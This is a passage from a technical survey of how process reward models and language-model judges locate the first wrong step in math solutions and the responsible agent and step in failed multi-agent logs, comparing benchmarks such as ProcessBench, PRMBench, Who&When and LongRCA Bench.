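The largest drop is at step 3, which has a 50% chance of being the first wrong step. Step 6 has the lowest score but only a 17% chance, because by then the solution had probably gone wrong already. The remaining 3% is the chance that there is no error. This method needs no threshold and gives the model's confidence in its answer.

The method works only if the scores are conditional probabilities, so the training has to make them so. For a faulty solution with its first wrong step at $z$, one part of the training loss is $-\log p(z)$. Minimising it raises $h$ at step $z$ and lowers it at every earlier step. Steps after $z$ do not appear in the formula, so this part of the loss never forces the model to decide whether a step that inherits an earlier error is itself wrong. Two other parts of the loss use only the final answer, raising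 $S(T)$ for solutions that end correctly and lowering it for those that don't.

The researchers measured how much the location labels help by withholding some or all of them. When the trained scorer chose among 128 model-generated answers to each problem, it picked a right answer 38.2% of the time without any location labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. This is indirect evidence about localization, because it measures how often the scorer picks a right answer, not how close it gets to a labelled error. The researchers also define the target slightly differently from ProcessBench. They say the reasoning "goes wrong" at the step after which it can no longer reach the right answer, which is closer to TraceElephant's point of inevitable failure than to a first mistake.

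### Labels from people and labels from reruns

A process reward model (PRM) learns from solutions whose steps are labeled, and the source of those labels matters a great deal. The best-known human-labeled set is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Annotators marked each step of model-written solutions to competition problems as good, neutral or bad. When Zheng and colleagues train on it, they treat good and neutral steps as right and bad steps as wrong.

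Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues introduced an automatic method in 2024 under the name Math-Shepherd. It requires only the correct final answer to each problem. A computer cuts the solution off after step $t$, has a language model finish it $K$ times and counts how many of the continuations reach the right answer:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\text{continuation } k \text{ from step } t \text{ ends correctly}]$$

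The trainer can use $v_t$ itself as a *soft* label or turn it into a *hard* label of right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried both with $K=8$ in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. For hard labels, they called a step right if at least one of the eight continuations succeeded. They also tried raising this cut-off, and every increase made the resulting PRM worse.

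However, $v_t$ measures whether the model doing the continuing can still solve the problem from there. That depends on the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the model as well as on whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and repairs the mistake in one continuation out of ten. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1-0.9^8 = 57\%$, so the wrong step is more likely than not to be labelled "right", and the label "wrong" then falls on a later step or on none. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only one continuation in ten succeeds. The chance that all eight fail is 43%, and in that case a correct step before the real error is labelled "wrong". Since $v_t$ has the same expected value in both cases, no cut-off on $v_t$ can separate the two steps.

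On the cosine problem, a strong model continuing from the third paragraph might go back, correct the sign error ($\cos 208^\circ$ is negative and $\cos 28^\circ$ is positive), and arrive at 152. The false identity would then pass as a correct step. A weak model might fail eight times when continuing from the second paragraph, even though the solution contains no error up to that point.

The team trained PRMs on labels from four sources and tested each PRM on ProcessBench and *Best-of-8*. In Best-of-8, the PRM chooses one of eight answers to a problem, and the score is how often the chosen final answer is correct.

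| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1, average | Faulty Omni-MATH solutions, exact step | Correct Omni-MATH solutions passed | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |
| Reruns (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
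| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best localization from the smallest amount of data, even though the PRM800K annotators worked only on MATH problems, which are easier than those in Omni-MATH. The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. On the hardest problems, the rerun-trained PRM that used Math-Shepherd's data flags almost no errors, while the other rerun-trained PRM flags errors in nearly half of the correct solutions. The arithmetic above allows for both kinds of mistake, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

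The Best-of-8 results in the last column can understate how much the source of the labels matters. All four PRMs land within 1.6 points of each other, and all four do worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which is right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that Best-of-8 measures only whether the chosen solution's final answer is right, so a PRM gains nothing by marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. They also found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that those models were mostly checking the answer.

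Their remedy was to keep a solution for training only if the reruns and the judge placed its error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Using the same method on a larger pool, they built PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters, which score 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

### ProcessBench and its scores

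ProcessBench draws its problems from four collections of rising difficulty: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems). Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models write solutions, then picked equal numbers with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from each other collection. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics read these solutions alongside reference solutions, because without the references they hesitated too long over olympiad problems.

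Three people read each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five agreed. Among the faulty solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on 66.7% of the GSM8K cases but only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH cases. So experts often disagree about which paragraph contains the first error, even when they have the correct answer. Because the test excludes the solutions people found most ambiguous, the tested models probably score a little higher than they would on everything the twelve models wrote.

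Checking only final answers misses wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In the annotations, 3.5% of such solutions to GSM8K problems contained a wrong step, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

The scores below are F1 values, which combine exact step accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Model | Type and year of the result | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
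|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, 2024 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM, 2024 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, 2024 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, 2025 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, 2025 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| uPRM | PRM trained without labels, 2026 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
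| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Judge, 2024 | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Judge, 2024 | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | Judge, 2024 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge, 2024 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Judge, 2024 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues concluded that PRMs lagged behind the better judges and that their performance dropped sharply on hard problems. A month later, the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the filtered labels outscored GPT-4o and every open judge in the comparison, including QwQ, a model more than four times its size. The earlier weakness therefore came largely from the training labels. Only o1-mini stayed ahead, at 87.9, and its score fell less than the other models' as the problems got harder. Developers have since released much stronger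 reasoning models, so these scores reflect the models of 2024 and early 2025, not the upper limit of performance.

The judges differ in ways the averages don't show. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B finds the right step in 31.0% of the faulty solutions and passes 94.1% of the correct ones. QwQ finds the step in 61.4% but passes only 54.6%, so it reports an error in nearly half of the correct solutions. Of these two, QwQ is more useful for getting a shortlist of places to look, while Llama is better for discarding bad solutions without losing good ones. o1-mini does better than either on both measures, at 80.2% and 95.6%. These accuracies don't show whether a judge that missed the labelled step reported a different one or no error at all, so ProcessBench cannot give a separate figure for how often a judge detects that a faulty solution contains an error.

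Harder problems also have longer solutions, which may explain part of the decline. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps in GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes 96.4% of them, and 8.7 steps in OlympiadBench, where it passes 85.5%. If false alarms are independent across steps and every solution has the average length, the model wrongly flags about 0.7% of correct steps in GSM8K and 1.8% in OlympiadBench. At the GSM8K rate, it would have passed 94% of the OlympiadBench solutions. By this rough estimate, length accounts for 2 or 3 of the 11 percentage points lost, and the rest comes from mathematics that is harder to check.

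A reward model can be good at choosing among finished solutions but poor at finding the first error. The outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and the PRM of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, are almost level in Best-of-8, at 68.9% and 69.3%. To locate errors with the outcome reward model, Zhang and colleagues split each solution of $N$ steps into $N$ separate inputs and scored them one by one. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3.

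ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. These are a stricter test because the final answer doesn't reveal the error. The 72-billion-parameter PRM identified the first wrong step in 66% of them, counting every case equally, and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B did so in 14%.

ProcessBench solutions average between 5 and 9 steps, and the twelve models that wrote them mostly went straight from problem to answer. QwQ's review of the cosine problem, by contrast, contains doubts, trial calculations and identities that it considers and then drops. If an annotator applied the first-wrong-step rule to such a text, a guess that the model withdrew two lines later could count as its first error. ProcessBench scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would find errors in a reasoning model's long chains of reasoning.

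### A PRM trained without labels

In May 2026, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues at EPFL presented a method that needs no labels in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They start from the observation that an ordinary language model already assigns a probability to the statement "this step is wrong". To score a candidate position, they write out the solution with a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position, then add up the log probabilities the model gives those signs. The sum has the same form as $\log p(t)$ in conditional reward modeling, with the model's probability of a plus sign in place of $1-h(t)$.

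Scoring one solution at a time gives only a crude judgment of where the error is. One method instead puts about thirteen solutions in a row, each with its candidate error position marked, and scores them together, so that the earlier ones serve as worked examples for the later ones. It then trains a process reward model (PRM) to prefer the positions with the highest joint score. The joint score can also be high when all the solutions carry the same label, for instance when every solution is labeled as having its error at step 1 or as having no error. The method therefore subtracts a penalty once more than about three quarters of a batch falls into those two patterns.

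Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM, uPRM, beats the crude judge by 8 to 14 points of F1 on the four collections. Both are built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 as an ordinary judge that wrote eight reviews and took a vote. That judge averaged an F1 of 52.2 and beat uPRM on all four collections. Letting the model write out its reasoning thus worked slightly better than the new training, although eight written reviews take far more computing than one pass of a PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may trail the best supervised PRMs at finding errors, but argue that it is still useful for choosing among answers.

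On Omni-MATH, uPRM finds the labelled wrong step in 34% of the faulty solutions and accepts 48% of the correct ones. Its main advantage is therefore lower cost, since it needs neither annotators nor correct final answers.

### Which kinds of error models miss

A single F1 score does not show which kinds of error a model misses. To measure this, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH*, which has 6,216 solutions with labels on 83,456 steps. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained one of eight kinds of flaw. A ninth category has only correct solutions, several for each problem, to test whether a model accepts more than one valid route. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

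The score combines how well a model identifies the wrong steps and how well it identifies the right ones. Random guessing gets 50.

| What GPT-4o changed | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added steps that contribute nothing | 80.2 | 50.4 | 68.5 |
| Made the reasoning circular | 81.7 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Contradicted an established fact | 84.8 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
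| Made two steps contradict each other | 85.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Used a rule that holds only in another setting | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
| Stated something false with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 71.8 |
| Left out a necessary condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Altered a true statement subtly | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| Nothing (several correct solutions) | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

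The PRM scores at chance level on superfluous steps and only somewhat above chance on circular reasoning. This is partly a matter of definition, since a superfluous step can be true and ProcessBench would not count it as an error. The low score on missing conditions is harder to excuse, because leaving out a condition is a mathematical error and ProcessBench counts it as one. This kind of error leaves no false statement to notice, so the reader has to know what should have been there.

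The models do better than people only in the row without errors, probably because they are biased towards approving steps, which helps when every step is right. Song and colleagues measured this bias directly. ReasonEval-7B, an open PRM, labelled 95.5% of the right steps correctly but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. The stronger judges have the same bias to a lesser degree. GPT-4o recognised 82.9% of the right steps and 58.2% of the wrong ones, and Gemini 2.0 Thinking recognised 89.0% and 49.8%.

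Song and colleagues also repeated the comparison with Best-of-8, using a different model to write the answers, and found almost no relation between how PRMs ranked on PRMBench and how they ranked at choosing answers. Seven PRMs whose PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5 chose the right answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time. Math-Shepherd's PRM, the weakest of the seven on PRMBench, came second at choosing answers.

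PRMBench grades each step separately, so its scores overstate how often a model would find the first error. In the altered solutions, the first wrong step is on average at position 7.8, after 6.8 correct ones. Gemini accepts 89% of correct steps and catches 49.8% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts every step before the first error and then catches the error is $0.89^{6.8} \times 0.498$, or about 23%. The chance would be higher if its false alarms cluster in a few solutions.

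## Naming the responsible agent and step in multi-agent logs

A math solution has one author, so a judge only has to find the wrong paragraph. When several agents share a task, a developer also needs to know which agent made the mistake in order to change the right instructions or tools. The agents quote, summarise and act on each other's messages, so one mistake can appear under several agents' names. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When to test whether a language model can name both the responsible agent and the decisive step.

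### Where the logs come from

The 184 failed logs come from 127 systems, in two groups. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, choosing the agents' names, instructions and tools. Each of these teams has at most four agents and contributed one log of 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team designed by people, in which an orchestrator plans the work and hands it to agents that browse the web or read files. These logs run from 5 to 130 steps, and *Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Pachedzhiev, 2026) reports an average of 51.6. Zhang and colleagues call the two groups algorithm-generated and hand-crafted, names that describe the teams rather than the errors.

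The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical research tasks. *DoVer* (2025), which re-examined part of the data, describes a question that requires finding a magazine article, opening the paper linked at the bottom and looking up a NASA award number in it.

### Three ways to read a log

In *whole-log reading*, the judge gets the question and the complete log, and names an agent, a step and a reason in one reply. It can compare the mistakes and their consequences. Zhang and colleagues did not number the steps in the log, so the judge has to count them itself. The count starts from zero, which the prompt shows only through an example. In the invented travel-spending run, the faulty currency note is the fourth entry, so the correct answer is 3. A judge that finds the note but counts from one wrongly answers 4, although it can still name the reader as the responsible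 agent.

In *step-by-step reading*, the judge reads the question and the log up to the current step, then decides whether the newest action contains an error that could hinder the work. It is instructed not to be overly critical. The procedure stops at the first "yes" and names the agent that acted there as responsible. The judge doesn't have to count or search, but it can't see what the action led to. In the invented run, a strict judge stops at step 2, where the reader opens the wrong year's file, before the reader corrects the mistake. A lenient judge might pass both steps 2 and 4, then stop at an inherited error or reach the end without naming anything. As with a PRM's threshold, false alarms add up over a long log. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has only a 23% chance of getting as far as step 30.

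*Bisection* cuts the log in half, has the judge choose a half, and repeats this until one step is left. That takes 4 rounds for 10 steps and 8 rounds for 130. The paper's pseudocode and prompt describe the choice differently. In the pseudocode, the judge sees only the first half of the current segment and decides whether it contains an error. In the invented run, this version would pick step 2, because the harmless slip is an error too. In the prompt, the judge sees the whole segment and picks the half more likely to contain the most critical mistake. The paper's cost formula counts the whole segment in each round, so the published scores probably come from the prompt version.

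When a judge searches a log by repeatedly choosing one half, it can't undo a wrong choice. If it chooses steps 6 to 10 because of the ledger error at step 9, it can't return to step 4, even if the decisive error is there. A judge that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time reaches the right step in 66% of 10-step logs but only 43% of 130-step logs. The judge also can't see anything outside the half it chose, and its instructions limit each reply to the name of a half, with no written reasoning.

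The procedures differ greatly in how much text the judge has to read. Let $C$ be the length of the question and instructions, $\ell$ the average length of a step, $n$ the number of steps, and $m$ the step at which step-by-step reading stops:

$$\text{whole log: } C + n\ell \qquad \text{step by step: } mC + \ell\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2} \qquad \text{bisection: about } C\log_2 n + 2n\ell$$

A step-by-step judge that finds nothing wrong in a 130-step log reads the equivalent of 8,515 steps, compared with about 260 for bisection and 130 for reading the whole log at once.

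### What GPT-4o achieved in 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran each procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4o, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without it. The table lists the with-answer figure first. The last row gives the best of Naagarajan and Streif's fixed-position rules.

| Procedure | Agent, generated logs | Agent, hand-crafted logs | Step, generated logs | Step, hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
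| Whole log | 54.3 / 51.1% | 55.2 / 53.4% | 12.5 / 13.5% | 5.3 / 3.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0% | 34.5 / 32.8% | 25.5 / 15.3% | 7.0 / 8.8% |
| Bisection | 44.1 / 30.1% | 51.7 / 36.2% | 24.0 / 16.6% | 6.9 / 6.9% |
| Random choice, as published | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.06% | 4.16% |
| Best fixed position | – | – | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) |

GPT-4o's best average accuracy over the four settings was 53.5% for the agent, from reading the whole log, and 14.2% for the step, from reading step by step. Random choice averaged 20.6% and 11.6%. GPT-4o was therefore clearly useful for naming the agent but barely better than guessing at naming the step. On the hand-crafted logs, its best step accuracy was 8.8%, or about five logs, which was worse than a rule that always picks the last step.

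Two of the published random baselines look wrong. The 19% for naming the step in generated logs looks too high, because a random choice among 5 to 10 steps can reach it only if nearly every log has five steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these logs average 9 steps, which puts the chance level at 13% or less. The baseline for naming the agent in hand-crafted logs seems too low, because a random choice among at most five agents should be right at least 20% of the time. With these corrections, GPT-4o's lead over guessing shrinks for the agent in hand-crafted logs and grows for the step in generated logs. Whole-log reading is still at about chance level for the step in generated logs.

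Zhang and colleagues write that knowing the correct answer helped all three procedures on every measure. Their table supports this for identifying the agent but not for identifying the step. On the generated logs, the answer raised the step accuracy of step-by-step reading from 15.3% to 25.5%, but whole-log reading was a percentage point better without it. On the hand-crafted logs, step-by-step reading was also slightly better without it. If the correct answer is, say, 43,380 euros, the judge can see that the total is wrong but not which of ten steps caused the error.

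Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-crafted logs into five bands by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130 steps. Agent accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and step accuracy fell faster, most steeply for step-by-step reading. In the longest band, all three procedures had close to 0% step accuracy. The direction of the decline is clear, but its shape is uncertain because each band holds only about a dozen logs.

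The next table has the other results for the hand-crafted logs, averaged over the runs with and without the answer.

| Procedure | Tokens per log | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 17,106 | 4.4% | 12.1% | 30.2% | 43.1% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 7.9% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 33.6% |
| Bisection | 34,659 | 6.9% | 13.8% | 22.4% | 36.2% |
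| Hybrid | 149,177 | 12.3% | – | – | – |

Reading the log step by step is slightly more accurate than reading it whole when the answer must name the exact step, but it loses this lead once answers may be off by two steps. When they may be off by five, reading the whole log is clearly more accurate. In a 50-step log with the labeled step near the middle, a random guess would fall within five steps of the label 22% of the time.

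Step-by-step reading used about five times as many tokens as whole-log reading. If the judge had read every log to the end, the ratio would have been at least 26 on logs of this average length. So the judge usually stopped well before the end, as one would expect if step-by-step reading fails because the judge treats early slips as decisive.

The hybrid method reads the whole log to name the agent, then applies step-by-step reading only to that agent's steps. False alarms on the other agents' steps can no longer end the search, and step accuracy rises from 7.9% to 12.3%. The hybrid uses more tokens than the 104,826 its two parts use in total when run separately. Every check still includes the full history, and the search probably goes further into the log without the other agents' false alarms. The hybrid uses almost nine times as many tokens as whole-log reading and finds about seven of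 the decisive steps, as many as the rule that always names the last step.

Stronger reasoning models did not improve accuracy much in 2025. On the hand-crafted logs, OpenAI's o1 named the correct step 13.8% of the time when reading step by step and 10.3% when reading the whole log, but it was worse than GPT-4o at naming the agent from the whole log (41.4% against 54.3%). DeepSeek R1 scored below GPT-4o in three of four comparisons. Asking for a written reason helped more consistently. When Zhang and colleagues removed that request, agent accuracy on the generated logs fell by 7.4 points with whole-log reading, and step accuracy fell by 4.4 points with step-by-step reading.

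### Why the agent and the step favour different procedures

A judge that reads the whole log has two advantages in naming the responsible agent. It sees every mistake and can compare them, which matters because the annotators blamed the agent that made the most serious one. It also names the agent directly. In the other two procedures, the agent is whoever acted at the chosen step, so choosing the wrong step often means blaming the wrong agent.

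Zhang and colleagues attribute the opposite result for the step to the difficulty of finding one detail in a long text. A judge that reads step by step makes one small decision at a time, so it doesn't have to search. But it doesn't have to count either, because the program running the procedure tracks the step number. Numbering the steps in the log can separate the two explanations, and *DoVer* does this.

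In a repeat of whole-log reading with GPT-4o, 13.8% of the predicted steps on the hand-crafted logs and 20.6% on the generated ones lay beyond the end of the log. A judge that names step 14 of a 9-step log has obviously lost count. The *DoVer* team then put a number in front of each step, and all the impossible answers disappeared. Step accuracy (with the correct answer in the prompt, averaged over three runs) changed as follows:

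| Whole-log reading | Generated logs | Hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps and annotators' guidelines | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and annotators' guidelines | 45.8% | 23.6% |

Numbering the steps, with no other change, more than doubled accuracy on the generated logs and more than tripled it on the hand-crafted ones. With numbered steps, reading the whole log at once also beat the step-by-step scores that Zhang and colleagues had published for GPT-4o when it was given the answer, which were 25.5% and 7.0% respectively. The two teams ran their tests separately, so the comparison is not exact, but the gaps are too large to be explained by a different version of GPT-4o. Much of the apparent failure to find the step in 2025 was miscounting. Pachedzhiev got a similar result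 with a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the numbered hand-crafted logs whole and found the labelled step in 14 of 58, or 24.1%.

The same thesis shows that a judge can get the agent right and the step wrong, or the reverse, when it gives the two answers separately. GPT-4.1 mini named the labelled agent in 30 logs and the labelled step in 14, but got both right in only 12. It therefore named the right agent but the wrong step in 18 logs, and the right step but the wrong agent in two.

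Miscounting steps can't fully explain the errors on long logs. In 2025, more than half of the whole-log answers on the hand-crafted logs were over five steps from the label. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) plots the distances for whole-log reading with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and many of the hand-crafted cases are more than 30 steps off. Most answers on the generated logs are within five steps, but this is hard to avoid because those logs have at most ten steps. A judge that is 30 steps off has usually picked a different event. Even with numbered steps, GPT-4o missed the label in about four out of five hand-crafted logs.

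### The most-blamed agent over many logs

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each Magentic-One agent was blamed across all the hand-crafted logs. WebSurfer, the agent that browses the web, was blamed most often in the labels and by all three procedures. For two of the three procedures, the two most-blamed agents also matched the labels. These counts might therefore help a developer decide which agent to improve first, even though the individual verdicts are unreliable.

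Simple arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose a team has $K$ agents, and agent $j$ is responsible for a share $p_j$ of the failures. The judge names the right agent with probability $c$, and its wrong answers fall evenly on the other agents. The share of failures that it blames on agent $j$ is then

$$q_j = c\,p_j + \frac{1-c}{K-1}\,(1-p_j)$$

Ranking the agents by their share of the blame still gives the right order as long as the judge is better than a blind guess ($c > 1/K$), but the differences between them shrink. If four agents are responsible for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the failures and the judge is right half the time, their shares of the blame are 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%. A developer who divided their time according to these shares would spend far too much of it on the fourth agent.

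The weak point is the assumption that the judge's wrong answers are spread evenly across agents. If a judge tends to blame the orchestrator because it speaks most often, more logs will make the wrong ranking look more certain. The evidence is one ranking for one system, and a rule that always blamed WebSurfer without reading the logs would also have identified the top-ranked agent.

### The same procedures with the models of 2026

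*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-ran all three procedures on the 184 logs with three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the three models.

| Procedure | Agent | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% | 60.9–72.8% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% | 59.2–60.9% |
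| Bisection | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% | 60.9–64.7% |

Whole-log reading is still the worst at naming the exact step, but with a tolerance of one step its accuracy rises from about 16% to over 46% and passes that of step-by-step reading. In about 30% of the logs, the judge named a step directly next to the labelled one, compared with 12% to 20% for the other two procedures. Some of these answers may be real disagreements with the label, such as blaming the agent that accepted a bad result instead of the one that produced it. But whole-log reading has so many more of them that the excess is more likely due to miscounting, and numbering the steps would probably have raised its score here as well.

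Bisection was usually second in 2025 but is now the best of the three methods at finding the exact step with every model. Shen and colleagues found that recent judges reported mistakes even in successful runs. This tendency may have hurt step-by-step reading, because a judge that must stop at the first mistake it reports will then stop too early. In bisection, the judge chooses between two halves and doesn't have to decide whether an error exists.

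Deng and colleagues also ran the procedures on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, the collection with planted errors. All three found the exact step in 64% to 72% of these runs, compared with 15% to 38% on Who&When using the same models. The Pro runs are also shorter, and some have more than one accepted answer, so the planted errors are not the only difference between the two collections.

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues (not the group behind ProcessBench) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models and seven small open models.

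| Model | Step, generated logs | Step, hand-crafted logs | Agent, generated logs | Agent, hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Seven open models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | 7.9–22.2% | 0–10.7% | 23.8–41.3% | 17.9–60.7% |

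Zheng and colleagues call the procedure "direct prompting" and don't say which of the three it is. Their later table compares procedures for the open models, and its figures for the step-by-step procedure match these rows exactly. The researchers presumably used the same procedure for the larger models, but that comparison doesn't include them, and the researchers accessed them differently, through a software kit for the coding tool Cursor.

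The number of logs tested also has to be inferred, and it is probably about half of the full set. Every score on the generated logs is a multiple of 1/63 and every score on the hand-crafted logs is a multiple of 1/28, while the full groups have 126 and 58 logs. The paper mainly studies whether a model's internal activations reveal the wrong step, so the researchers needed some logs to train their detectors and probably tested on the rest. The hand-crafted logs in the test seem to be unusually short. The paper gives their average as 29 steps, against 51.6 for all 58. If that average describes the held-back logs, part of the progress on hand-crafted logs since 2025 comes from testing on an easier sample.

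The sample is also too small to rank the models. Opus 5 found the step in 10 of the 28 hand-crafted logs, Opus 4.8 in 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7. A score of 10 out of 28 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 21% and 54%. On the generated logs, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each found 32 of 63.

The five commercial models found the decisive step in 7 to 11 of the 28 hand-crafted logs, while the best open model found it in 3 and another open model found it in none. This is a large difference even for such a small sample, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as modest and see no clear benefit from larger models. The small open models do show no trend with size.

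Progress in naming the agent is more striking. In 2025, GPT-4o with step-by-step reading named the right agent in about a third of the hand-crafted logs. Opus 5 named it in 23 of 28. Zheng and colleagues take the agent from the chosen step, so Opus 5 must have picked a wrong step by the right agent in 13 logs, more often than it picked the right step. In those logs, a developer would know which agent's instructions to read but would still have to search its messages for the mistake.

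Progress in naming the step looks smaller when compared with the numbered whole-log results. GPT-5 reached 45.8% on the generated logs and 23.6% on the hand-crafted ones in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 50.8% and 25.0%. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 had the correct answers and the annotators' guidelines in its prompt, and it read all the logs. Its average agent and step scores on the hand-crafted logs are also identical to GPT-4o's in the same table, which may be a copying error.

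Doubtful labels may be lowering the scores. *DoVer* re-annotated the hand-crafted logs that came from GAIA questions and found several where the labelled step seemed wrong or another step was equally defensible. Often the agents had made several attempts at the question, each with its own mistake, so an annotator could justify choosing a step from any of them. *DoVer* attributes much of the remaining error to such labels. In its own count, however, the models agreed with the labels more often on the uncertain cases than on the clear ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if bad labels were the main obstacle.

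## Accuracy on runs of a hundred steps and more

Only about a dozen Who&When logs have around 100 steps or more, too few to show how well judges do on long runs. LongRCA Bench tests judges on the same task using 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps.

Zhang and colleagues collected these runs from teams of agents working on five existing benchmarks, and kept only attempts that the official evaluator had marked as failed. Trip planning (TravelPlanner) supplies 60% of the runs, and the rest come from software repair (SWE-bench Pro), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2), service tasks such as bookings (VitaBench) and operating websites (WebArena Verified). The median run continues for 48 steps after the labelled error, and 28.4% of the runs continue for more than 100, so a great deal of later work rests on the original mistake.

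### The three reading procedures on LongRCA Bench

The judge in the main experiment is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models. Each cell gives exact step accuracy, then accuracy within five steps.

| Source | Runs | Average steps | Whole log | Step by step | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 128 | 287 | 1.6 / 4.7% | 0.8 / 10.2% | 0.8 / 3.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 42 | 272 | 7.1 / 21.4% | 4.8 / 16.7% | 4.8 / 23.8% |
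| TravelPlanner | 685 | 166 | 4.5 / 15.2% | 3.5 / 13.0% | 2.0 / 9.5% |
| VitaBench | 108 | 55 | 19.4 / 41.7% | 12.0 / 30.6% | 12.0 / 32.4% |
| WebArena Verified | 177 | 59 | 16.9 / 35.6% | 11.3 / 28.8% | 5.1 / 20.9% |
| All runs | 1,140 | 156 | 7.6 / 19.9% | 5.3 / 16.9% | 3.4 / 13.3% |

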